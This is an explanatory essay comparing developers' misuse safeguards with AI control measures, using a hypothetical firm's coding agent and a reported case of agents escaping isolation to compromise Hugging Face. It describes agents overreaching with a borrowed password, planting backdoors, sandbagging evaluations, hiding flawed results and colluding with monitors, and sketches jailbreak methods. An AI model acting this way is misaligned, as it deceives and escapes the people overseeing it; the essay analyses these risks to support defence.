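# Release safeguards that trust the AI model and control measures that do not

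## Who the safeguards are meant to stop

Companies that release AI models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. These protections are called release safeguards, and most of them exist to stop people from doing harm with the model. Researchers in AI control worry about the model itself, and design safeguards that should limit the damage even if the model works against the people running it. A third approach, taken from ordinary computer security, restricts what the model can reach, so its reasons for misbehaving matter much less.

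Businesses had little reason to choose between these approaches when the models they used only wrote text for a person to read, but they have more reason now that models can run code, change files and send messages.

### A firm and its coding agent

The developer is the company that trains and releases a model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the released model in its own systems or products, and the user is whoever gives the model instructions. An agent is a model with tools it can use to act.

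OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses similar terms in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls on governments to require developers, deployers, users and "inference providers" (services that host and run models) to secure the systems they control. OpenAI defines deployers a little more narrowly, as organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users. The wider sense is more useful for agents, because an organisation that uses an agent only on its own systems still decides what the agent can access.

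A software firm might subscribe to a coding agent that anyone can buy. The firm gives the agent write access to its code repositories, which hold its products' source code, and to its deployment pipeline, the automated chain that tests new code and puts it on live servers. The firm is the deployer, and its engineers are the users. When they type requests like "fix the login bug and ship it", the agent does both. It can therefore change the product that the firm's customers rely on, even though the agent's developer doesn't know which of the firm's servers hold customer data and the firm didn't observe the model's training.

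### What "trusted" means

The designer of a safeguard has to decide whom it should stop and what it can rely on. A lock on an office door stops burglars and relies on the staff who carry keys. It does not stop an employee who steals, but that is not a defect in the lock.

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if a protection fails when that component fails. A trusted component can still be unreliable, so engineers try to keep the trusted parts few and simple.

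If the firm protects its payment code only by instructing the agent not to change it, the firm is trusting the agent. The firm could instead have the repository server reject any change to that code that lacks a human reviewer's signature, which would shift its trust to the server and the reviewer. The payment code would then stay unchanged even if the agent were confused or hostile, provided that the agent cannot change the server's settings and the reviewer reads each change before signing it.

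Trained refusals are a release safeguard that depends heavily on the model itself, because the developer relies on the model to refuse users' harmful requests. This makes sense under what can be called the trusted-model assumption, that the model is cooperative and the threat therefore comes from users or other outsiders. AI control researchers drop that assumption for the strong model, but they still have to trust something. In trusted monitoring, for instance, they use a weaker model, which they judge unlikely to scheme, to check the stronger model's actions, and the check is useless if the weaker model fails.

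### A grid of adversaries

Most of the cases sort themselves by whether the user is honest or hostile and whether the model cooperates.

| | Cooperative model | Uncooperative model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user | Ordinary work, including honest errors | The case behind AI control |
| Hostile user | The case behind release safeguards | Both threats at once |

Designers of release safeguards assumed a hostile user and a cooperative model. For example, someone might buy the same coding agent that the firm uses and ask it to write software for breaking into a hospital's computers. The developer wants the model to refuse, a classifier to notice if it doesn't, and a way to find the account afterwards.

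AI control addresses cases where the user is honest but the model is uncooperative. For example, one of the firm's engineers asks for a routine change to the login page, and the agent makes it but also adds a backdoor. A filter that looks only for bad requests would miss this because the request is harmless. If the user and the model are both hostile, the deployer needs both release safeguards and control measures, because the user can't be expected to report what the model does.

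*Risk Areas*, an online summary of a longer safety report, sorts risks by adversary rather than by type of harm, so that risks with different remedies fall into different categories. For example, customer data may leak because an employee asked the agent to steal it or because the agent sent it out unprompted. The harm is identical, but vetting employees helps only in the first case. The summary therefore separates misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. It also has categories for mistakes and for structural risks. Structural risks, which are harms that arise from several agents interacting with no single one at fault, do not fit on the grid.

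Some attackers are not users at all. An agent reads a great deal that its user did not write, such as bug reports, web pages and the documentation of other people's software, and an attacker can plant instructions there, which is called prompt injection. The agent can then end up acting for the attacker even if the firm's engineer is honest and the model has no contrary aims of its own. Release safeguards against hostile account holders miss this attacker because there is no account to close. To the firm, the result can look just like a model that has turned against it, so it would be unwise to build defences that work only once somebody has established which of the two it was.

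### Four meanings of "cannot be trusted"

People who say that a model cannot be trusted may mean that it makes errors, that it oversteps, that it is misaligned, or that it is working against them. As a result, they often argue without realizing that they are talking about different problems.

In the mildest case, the agent makes a mistake. It is trying to do what the engineer asked, but it misreads a configuration file and ships a change that takes the firm's website down. Tests and a quick way to undo changes can handle many such mistakes, as they do with human programmers.

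Overreach is unauthorised action in pursuit of a legitimately assigned task. For example, an engineer asks an agent to get the firm's release out, but the release is waiting for a manager's approval. The agent finds the manager's password in an old script and approves the release itself, though the engineer did not want it to bypass the manager.

The best-known real case of overreach occurred in July 2026 during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The episode is good evidence that agents can go far beyond their instructions, but poor evidence of how often a released product would do so, because OpenAI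 had reduced the safeguards for the test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* similarly concludes from the case that advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing the goals people assign them.

Misalignment is the broadest term. A misaligned model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and deployer did not intend, whether or not it conceals them. By this definition, overreach is one form of misalignment, and OpenAI describes the Hugging Face episode as misaligned model activity. *Risk Areas* uses a narrower definition, which requires the system to know that the developer did not intend the action and treats harm it causes unknowingly as a mistake. The distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to apply. The firm can see from its logs that the agent used the manager's password, but it has no good way to tell whether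 the agent in any sense knew that this was off limits, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

Deliberate opposition is the narrowest and most serious case. An adversarial model works against its overseers and may hide this. Here the agent puts a subtle weakness into the login code and describes the change as tidying up. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will have an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, assess whether its models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

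OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets out three tiers of "loss of control" risk. One example in the middle tier is a model that can insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review. The example concerns ability and doesn't imply that any model is inclined to do this. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory. Still, such a model would be a problem for a firm whose main safeguard is a senior engineer reading the agent's code, because the engineer could miss the vulnerabilities.

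Evidence about one of these failures is only limited evidence about the others. An agent that uses someone else's password without permission to finish its task has shown that it will break a rule, but not that it has a plan of its own. A low error rate is also weak evidence against opposition, because a model that wanted to keep its access would have good reason to do its work well.

### OpenAI's two lists

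OpenAI's official policy separates safeguards against hostile users from safeguards against uncooperative models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out how the company decides what protections a dangerous model needs before release. The framework's list of safeguards against malicious users covers refusals, usage monitoring and control over who gets access. A separate list for misaligned models includes evidence of good alignment, oversight and restricted permissions. Each list has its own appendix of suggested tests, though OpenAI says the examples are illustrative and not a checklist for any particular launch.

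OpenAI's appendix on misaligned models discusses models that carry out severe harm on their own "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary". This wording is broad enough to include prompt injection, although the appendix does not name it.

The two lists apply in different places. OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold in each. At the High level the requirements are as follows:

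| Capability at High level | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Before external deployment | None specified |
| Cybersecurity | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | None specified | None specified |

All three also require security controls. When a model with High cyber capability is released to the public, the table requires protection against its users. It requires protection against the model itself when OpenAI uses the model internally at large scale. OpenAI says it fears that such a model, if it could also act autonomously for long stretches, might bypass the monitoring and containment that the company uses to manage every other risk. But the software firm's use is external, so the requirement to protect against the model doesn't cover it.

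The table omits part of the framework. OpenAI also proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines High or Critical capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It does not limit that report to internal use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower bar, with examples starting above 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An agent that wiped the firm's repositories could put the firm out of business without coming near either framework's threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers lesser harms, but neither framework's list of harms was written to cover them.

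*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the April 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment, because the previous version had a single sentence on alignment. It found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objected that the framework doesn't specify what level of assurance safeguards must reach.

The objection about assurance has some weight. OpenAI promises an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and publishes no figure for any of them.

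### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* links the decision to the Hugging Face breach and to OpenAI's finding that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside organisations are to take part in the revision, but gives no publication date.

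No new version was known as of early December 2026. OpenAI's *Safety*, a running list of its safety posts, has none among its entries from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, mentions work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. It does not say whether the framework is the promised replacement.

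The delay is awkward because OpenAI said in the April 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, but the post still linked to the 2025 framework. The post also keeps the old division, with one heading for robustness against cyber abuse and another for alignment and monitoring.

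OpenAI's practice now goes further than its published rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that it monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Some external deployments, which include the software firm's agent, may therefore not be monitored.

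## The case for trusting a tested model and guarding against its users

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put much the same series of protections between a customer and a public model. Two requests show what each protection does. One is from a stranger who wants the coding agent to write software for breaking into a hospital's computers, and the other is from the engineer whose agent used a manager's password to approve a release. The protections handle the stranger's request fairly well but do much less for the engineer.

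### The usage policy

The stranger has broken the rules before the model answers, because customers must accept a usage policy to use a model and all three companies forbid this sort of request. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that facilitates malware. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars unauthorised access to systems. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks usage policies, dates Anthropic's current version to 12 November 2026.

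These are rules for people. OpenAI writes that it assumes "the very best of our users", but most of the document lists prohibited uses.

The companies treat agents differently. Anthropic has the most explicit clause, which requires users to ensure that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including in what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had already announced changes on cybersecurity and agentic use, effective 15 September 2025. Google's Cloud Acceptable Use Policy covers customers' use of AI agents, and Google can suspend or terminate service to customers who break the rules. Google's 2024 policy has no clause on agents. OpenAI's general policy doesn't mention them either, though its *Terms & policies* page lists a separate policy for "business agents". The closest rule in the general policy forbids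 customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as medicine, credit or critical infrastructure, without human review.

Every example in Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is something a user might use an agent to do, such as accessing another person's account with their stored credentials and without authorisation. The firm's agent did roughly that with the manager's password, but the engineer had not used it for that purpose and would have said no if it had asked. Anthropic's main policy still makes the firm responsible for the agent's compliance, which gives the firm a reason to supervise the agent but doesn't itself stop the agent.

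Anthropic trusts the model much less when it controls hardware. Its policy has special requirements when Claude's output drives machinery that could injure someone and no person approves the commands. A qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. Any limits on speed, force, dose and the like must come from the equipment or from a controller "independent of model output". A firm that followed this rule would have some protection even if the model were hostile. The policy has no equivalent requirement for an agent that can change the software on a firm's live servers.

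### Trained refusals

If the stranger ignores the policy, the next obstacle is the model's training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the usual methods. Developers collect examples of good responses, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. They also ask people to compare several answers, and reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. In a newer variant, an AI system judges the answers using written principles.

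OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document, sets out principles for how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised it in October 2026, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, CNA reported.

Refusals guard against users but depend on the model, so attackers target the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. The Forum's examples include rephrasing the request, splitting it into steps and placing it in a different context. Anyone who can train the model further can sometimes undo its safety training with a few dozen harmful examples.

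OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. OpenAI has also trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, which means Astra may be more cautious with a stranger than with an engineer.

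The engineer's request contains nothing for the model to refuse. Any restraint has to come from another part of its training, which teaches it to stay within the scope of its task, and here the model judges its own conduct. The Model Spec does cover this risk. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI now recognises three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures that originate with the model. The earlier version separated misaligned goals from execution errors, and thezvi would have kept them separate. OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, though thezvi reports the view that this change makes no functional difference.

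### The misuse classifier

A misuse classifier is a separate program, so it can still work after a jailbreak has succeeded. It checks the request, the response or both for listed kinds of harm. The simplest version is an ordinary language model told what to look for. Developers can also train a model for the job, or use a "linear probe", a small statistical test on the main model's internal activity. The Frontier Model Forum lists all of these as current methods.

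OpenAI's list of safeguards against malicious users also includes monitoring aggregate usage patterns. This should help against someone who splits a forbidden task into many harmless-looking ones. When a classifier flags an exchange, the system can block it automatically or send it to a human reviewer.

Most customers are honest, so even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches all 10 but also flags one harmless request in a thousand. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms along with the 10 real ones. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has the same problem. If the developer blocks everything the classifier flags, about a hundred honest requests fail for every harmful one. Anthropic allows for this by telling customers in its policy that a block does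 not by itself indicate a violation. Security researchers and biologists are probably affected most, because their ordinary work resembles the harmful requests the classifier is meant to catch.

Running a second program on every exchange also adds cost. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's overview of Astra gives a figure for that cost or for the rate of false alarms.

The stranger's request and the code the model would return are both obvious targets for a classifier. In the engineer's case, the request is routine and the harmful step is a login with a valid password. A classifier may catch some unrequested actions that happen to resemble misuse, but this login looks like ordinary work.

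### Account review and bans

If a user disguises a request well enough to get past the classifier, the developer can still find the account afterwards. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human review, and notifies people when it confirms a violation. Repeat offenders may lose some access to Google's AI products or their Google account, and they can appeal. Anthropic's penalties range from a warning to slower or limited service to termination. OpenAI's list of safeguards also includes channels to law enforcement.

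A company that reviews accounts for abuse has to keep records, so honest customers give up some confidentiality. Google Cloud may log customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and promises not to train models on them. Some customers' contracts don't give Google the right to have people review the logs. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* page also requires businesses that use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Google's platform to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic.

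A ban works if the account holder is the source of the danger and stays away, so Anthropic forbids banned customers from returning through another account and forbids anyone else from giving them access. This is a reasonable way to treat the stranger. Closing the software firm's account would stop the agent, but it would penalize the victim. The same model would also keep working for every other customer, with the same tendency to borrow passwords.

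### Vetted access

Some legitimate users need the same help that a malicious user would want. A penetration tester, for example, attacks a client's systems with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which eligible customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for specific partners after considering the partner, its proposed use, its commitments and the safeguards. It also requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement.

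Vetting gives the developer information only about the customer, yet it can make the model's cooperation more important, because a verified customer may work with fewer blocks. Suppose the tester's agent finishes with the client's server and moves on to a supplier's server, which nobody has authorised it to touch. A cybersecurity classifier might have stopped the agent on an ordinary account, but the developer may have deliberately relaxed that classifier for the tester.

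### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to use these safeguards to argue that, when a model reaches High capability, it has dealt with all plausible known ways a malicious user could cause severe harm. OpenAI can make any of three claims, and one may be enough for a given route to harm.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Possible safeguards | Possible tests |
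|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Refusal training, removal of dangerous knowledge, resistance to jailbreaks | Attacks by experts and automated systems, frequency of jailbreaks in past deployments, public bounties and benchmarks |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Classifiers, automatic blocking, human investigators, bans | Accuracy of each monitor, speed of enforcement, time taken to patch a new jailbreak, attempts to open accounts undetected |
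| Trust-based access | The people with access will not use it for severe harm | Identity checks, special policies for some customers, limits on usage or further training | Gradual release to wider groups, with close monitoring for abuse |

Robustness tests rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. OpenAI proposes to measure "success per resources", meaning the resources an attacker needs to get through. This is a better measure than pass or fail, because an attacker with enough time will probably get through most safeguards.

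For monitors, OpenAI proposes measuring precision, the share of alarms caused by real attacks, and recall, the share of real attacks that set off an alarm. The invented classifier above has perfect recall but a precision of about 1%, so a developer that reported only its recall would make it sound excellent.

OpenAI measures dangerous capability separately, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could extract. It used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, but it now calls that approach flawed. It doesn't say why, but one problem is that a weak safeguard will look as good as a strong one if nobody in the test tries to talk the model out of a refusal.

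For Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing, new rounds of automated attacks, and checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work. The overview presents the results as an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not say how many hours or dollars a successful jailbreak of Astra takes, which is the figure the framework's own measure requires.

Trust-based access is the least thoroughly tested of the three. A red team can attack a filter right away, but it can't easily test a prediction about what a customer will do next year. A patient attacker with a respectable employer could pass the identity check and behave well throughout the gradual release.

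*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the directions on misuse acceptable, but the complaint about assurance applies here too, because a developer can measure how hard its safeguards are to beat without knowing whether that is hard enough.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has worked on this gap with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, sets out how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains the method for a wider audience.

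The developer first hires people to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to bypass them. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so the developer can test the components separately and combine the results. One team might measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, while another measures how long a banned user needs to get back in.

The developer then puts this estimate into an "uplift model", along with results from tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities and assumptions about who the attackers are. Uplift is how much the assistant helps people who want to do harm, compared with what they could manage without it. The result is an estimate of how far the safeguards discourage misuse, and so of how much risk remains.

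In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, 1,000 people a year would try to use the assistant for some serious crime. Without safeguards, 20 of them would succeed only because of its help. Red-teamers find that evading the safeguards takes 40 hours of skilled work. If the developer estimates that nine in ten would-be criminals give up before then, 100 people persist, and the expected number of extra crimes falls from 20 to 2. The developer can compare that number with a limit it set in advance.

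The estimate will not stay at 2. Somebody may publish a new jailbreak that cuts the work to an hour. Perhaps only half would then give up, and the expected number would rise to 10. The safety case therefore includes a continuous signal of risk during deployment, for example from repeated testing or a programme that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. If the estimate rises too far, the developer has to improve the safeguards or change the deployment.

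This is better than reporting that a model "passed red-teaming", because anyone who disagrees can point to the number they dispute. In the toy version, I would dispute the nine-in-ten figure.

 

Red-teamers can time their own attacks, but nobody has a good way to observe how many criminals give up after repeated refusals. The toy version also assumes that people who persist are no more capable than those who quit. This is probably too optimistic, because the most determined attackers may well be the most skilled.

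Neither AISI's explanation nor the paper's abstract mentions harm that the model starts itself. AISI defines misuse safeguards as measures to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions, and every quantity in the argument concerns malicious people. The engineer who wanted a release out did not try to evade anything, so a calculation of this kind would leave the engineer out of the number of attackers and the agent's use of the manager's password out of the expected harm.

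That is a fair limit for a safety case about misuse, and AISI notes that some developers will need to account for other threat models. But readers could mistakenly take a low result to cover the whole deployment.

### Why a developer might reasonably trust the model

Defenders of this approach can argue that it focuses on users because they are the known source of trouble. A developer that offers a model to millions of people can be confident that some of them are criminals who will deliberately search for weaknesses. OpenAI already investigates misuse of its products, including covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The three companies' usage policies contain no counts of bans or attacks, so they are poor evidence of how common misuse is. Still, a developer with limited staff would sensibly start with the threat it has already faced. The Hugging Face breach weakens this argument somewhat,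 because OpenAI has now had serious trouble with its own agents too, though in a test with reduced safeguards.

The developer also does not have to trust the model blindly. OpenAI describes increasing its trust in a model in stages. During training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, sealed environments that restrict what the model can reach. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage. As the model gains broader access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. Employers treat new staff in much the same way, and few would keep a good employee on probation indefinitely.

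OpenAI has some results to support this. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls, and significantly more robust to prompt injection. These are OpenAI's own comparisons with its previous model, and it is disputed whether such tests justify this much confidence.

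The best argument for trust is that a cooperative model is itself a very good safeguard. A cooperative agent that came across the manager's password would leave it alone and tell the engineer that the release was waiting for approval. Nobody at the firm would have had to foresee the problem, write a rule about it or read a log. The agent also usually knows more about its task than an outside monitor does, and it is present at every step, even in the systems of customers who have set up no protections. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. On this view OpenAI is right, because every other measure is a way of catching actions that a better model would not have attempted.

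The Frontier Model Forum suggests that models with stronger behavioural alignment might also need fewer limits on access. Alignment would then make the product both safer and more useful for customers, which few safety measures do.

Guarding against the model itself, by contrast, costs money. OpenAI acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra for misalignment in its external deployment. In August, The Next Web put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Misuse classifiers are an additional cost.

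Control measures can also make a model less useful. Suppose a firm's agent takes 200 steps to fix a bug, and an engineer spends 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals take 100 minutes, in which time the engineer might have fixed the bug alone. The firm will probably stop using the agent or, more likely, approve its steps without reading them. If the model is cooperative, the firm gains very little from the approvals.

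That condition matters because a model's training largely determines whether it refuses harmful requests, stays within the limits of a task and reports honestly what it has done, so a flaw in the training could weaken all three together. The classifiers and account reviews would remain, but developers built those mainly to watch the user. A developer that relies on alignment for protection against the model therefore depends heavily on one safeguard, whereas misuse safeguards can fail one at a time and leave others in place.

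OpenAI calls alignment the primary lever but does not rely on it alone. In the same passage, it announces that it has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. If the software firm's agent runs on Astra, OpenAI has some chance of noticing the borrowed password, though the monitoring may not stop the release.

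## The case for safeguards that hold even if the model is adversarial

Suppose the software firm's agent works for six months without once borrowing a password. The agent may be cooperative, but an adversarial model waiting for a better opportunity would also leave the passwords alone, because it might lose its access if it used one. Another six months of good behavior still wouldn't tell the firm which kind of model it had.

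Researchers in AI control want safeguards that work without anyone having to establish whether a firm's model is adversarial.

### Why good behaviour proves so little

Good behaviour is evidence that a model is cooperative only to the extent that an adversarial model would have behaved worse. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model is adversarial, and that a cooperative model would pass the developer's tests 98% of the time. If an adversarial model would recognise the tests and pass just as often, a pass leaves the chance at 1%. If an adversarial model would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. The tests are therefore most useful for ruling out a clumsy adversary, which is the kind the developer had least reason to fear.

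Training has a similar problem. Developers often use one AI model to judge another's behaviour and train the second model on the verdicts. If the judge then stops finding bad behaviour, the second model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge doesn't notice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges both possibilities and says there is no reliable way yet to measure how misaligned a model is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, says models can now often tell when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy.

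Google DeepMind's response is to have two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model. The second combines monitoring with ordinary computer security, and should prevent severe harm even if the first fails. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at the company: "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?"

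A second line of defense is most useful if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends that monitors use different techniques from those used in training, since monitors are meant to catch what training missed. Casper and Mindermann warn that training a model on a monitor's output may make the monitor less reliable.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a plan to treat its internal agents as possible insider threats, like rogue employees who already have access to the office. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) summarises the plan.

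The case for these safeguards doesn't depend on today's models being adversarial. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* reports that the company thinks truly dangerous autonomous agents aren't here yet. Shah and Flynn describe a prototype monitor that has reviewed a million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood their instructions or pursued the task too aggressively.

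That finding is weak evidence that adversarial models are rare, because a count of flags leaves out whatever the monitor missed. It also suggests that control is useful even when models are not adversarial. An agent that uses a manager's password out of eagerness leaves much the same trail as one that does so out of hostility, so one monitor can catch both. Google DeepMind has already used what it learned from the prototype to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor helps the company respond when the agent accidentally deletes data.

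A safeguard that catches honest mistakes doesn't necessarily work against an adversarial model. If the firm asks the agent to report its own mistakes, it will hear about many honest ones, but an adversarial agent would leave out the backdoor.

### Three ways to check a stronger model

In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the deployer trusts checks the actions of a stronger, untrusted model. In untrusted monitoring, another copy of the untrusted model checks those actions, and the deployer relies on precautions against the two copies cooperating. In trusted editing, a weaker trusted model revises the stronger model's suspicious output before it takes effect.

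The engineer who asked for a routine change to the login page also got a backdoor. With trusted monitoring, a weaker, trusted model would read the new code and alert an engineer if it looked wrong. With untrusted monitoring, the monitor would be as skilled as the model that wrote the code, and so more likely to understand a subtle weakness, but the firm would have less reason to believe its reports. With trusted editing, the weaker model would rewrite the suspicious lines, and the firm would ship the rewritten version.

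The argument for trusting a weak model is that deception takes ability. To scheme, a model has to understand its situation and plan around the people watching it, and developers can test for those abilities. If a model clearly lacks them, the deployer doesn't need to know much about its motives.

A developer might use last year's model as the monitor on the grounds that it was well aligned. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, this works well if the developer is relying on alignment anyway, but it is much less convincing as part of a defence that is meant to hold even if alignment fails.

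The deployer also needs a planned response for when a monitor raises an alarm. The deployer could shut the agent down, but this is so disruptive that Google DeepMind's researchers would usually start with an audit, even if the monitor's confidence is very high. They also suggest replacing the suspicious action with one from a more trusted model, which is close to trusted editing. Another option is to have the same model try several times and use the least suspicious attempt. If every attempt looks suspicious, the deployer has a further reason to investigate.

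Blocking the action and doing nothing else is often the simplest response, but it isn't always safe. If a self-driving car is heading for a wall, somebody or something still has to steer. The firm could face a milder version of this problem if it stopped its agent halfway through moving the customer database to a new server, because a weaker model taking over might not be able to finish the job. Google DeepMind's researchers recommend periodic drills with the fallback system, partly because an agent that planned to misbehave later would have a reason to make itself indispensable.

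All three designs use AI to monitor AI. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told Axios that this arrangement fails if the monitor protects the other model by not reporting that model's failures. Casper and Mindermann call the unverified alignment of AI overseers a core research gap.

Song's objection is a serious problem for untrusted monitoring, which depends entirely on the precautions. It applies less to a monitor that is too weak to scheme, but such a monitor may not understand what the stronger model is doing. This problem will get worse if the strong models improve faster than the models that deployers are willing to trust. Human reviewers can help, and Casper and Mindermann list combining people with weaker trusted systems as a direction for research.

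Some sabotage may not involve any obviously harmful action. Shah told Kahn that an agent could do harm by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws, so that people draw the wrong conclusions. If the firm's agent wrote a persuasive but misleading report that the old login system was safe to keep, this would look like ordinary report writing to the monitor. Google DeepMind counts this among the hardest kinds of harm to detect.

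UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, concludes that existing oversight largely works for today's systems but depends on properties that are likely to erode. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions and adding control measures will be enough to prevent harm. If not, developers will need stronger pre-release evidence that the model itself is aligned, even though control was meant to make such evidence less important.

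Casper and Mindermann also worry that methods for overseeing very capable models may encourage companies to build models that people cannot reliably monitor. This is a reasonable concern about developers, who decide what to build, but it applies less to the software firm, which has to deal with whatever agents are on the market.

### OpenAI's five claims about a misaligned model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists five claims the company could make to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. Three depend on the properties of the model itself, and two depend on the system around it.

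| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | What it rests on | Proposed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm on its own | The model's limits | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming | The model's character | Red-teaming, and the record of past deployments |
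| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm | The model's character | Large-scale use or realistic trials |
| System oversight | AI monitors and people detect and stop harmful actions | Monitors, reviewers and logs | Red-teamers who play a hostile agent, and studies of whether people act on alerts in time |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need | Containment and permissions | Attacks on the containment, including on easier versions of it |

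Lack of autonomy is an excellent protection because it prevents a model from carrying out a long attack, whatever its motives. But the firm bought the agent because it can work alone, and OpenAI can now hardly argue that Astra lacks the autonomy for a cyberattack. OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability as the ability to find and exploit serious weaknesses in well-defended systems with little or no human direction. In August 2026 it said only that Astra might have reached that level, but on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had.

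Even for weaker models, the claim depends on test scores, and a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's remedy is to find a test method that overcomes sandbagging, or else to assume that the model's capability matches a cautious upper estimate.

OpenAI would accept the absence of significant signs of unexpected failures in past deployments as part of the evidence that a model's values are aligned. But a patient adversarial model would produce the same record. Red-teamers can try to provoke the model into misbehaving, which is better than waiting, but their success depends on the model not realising that it is being tested.

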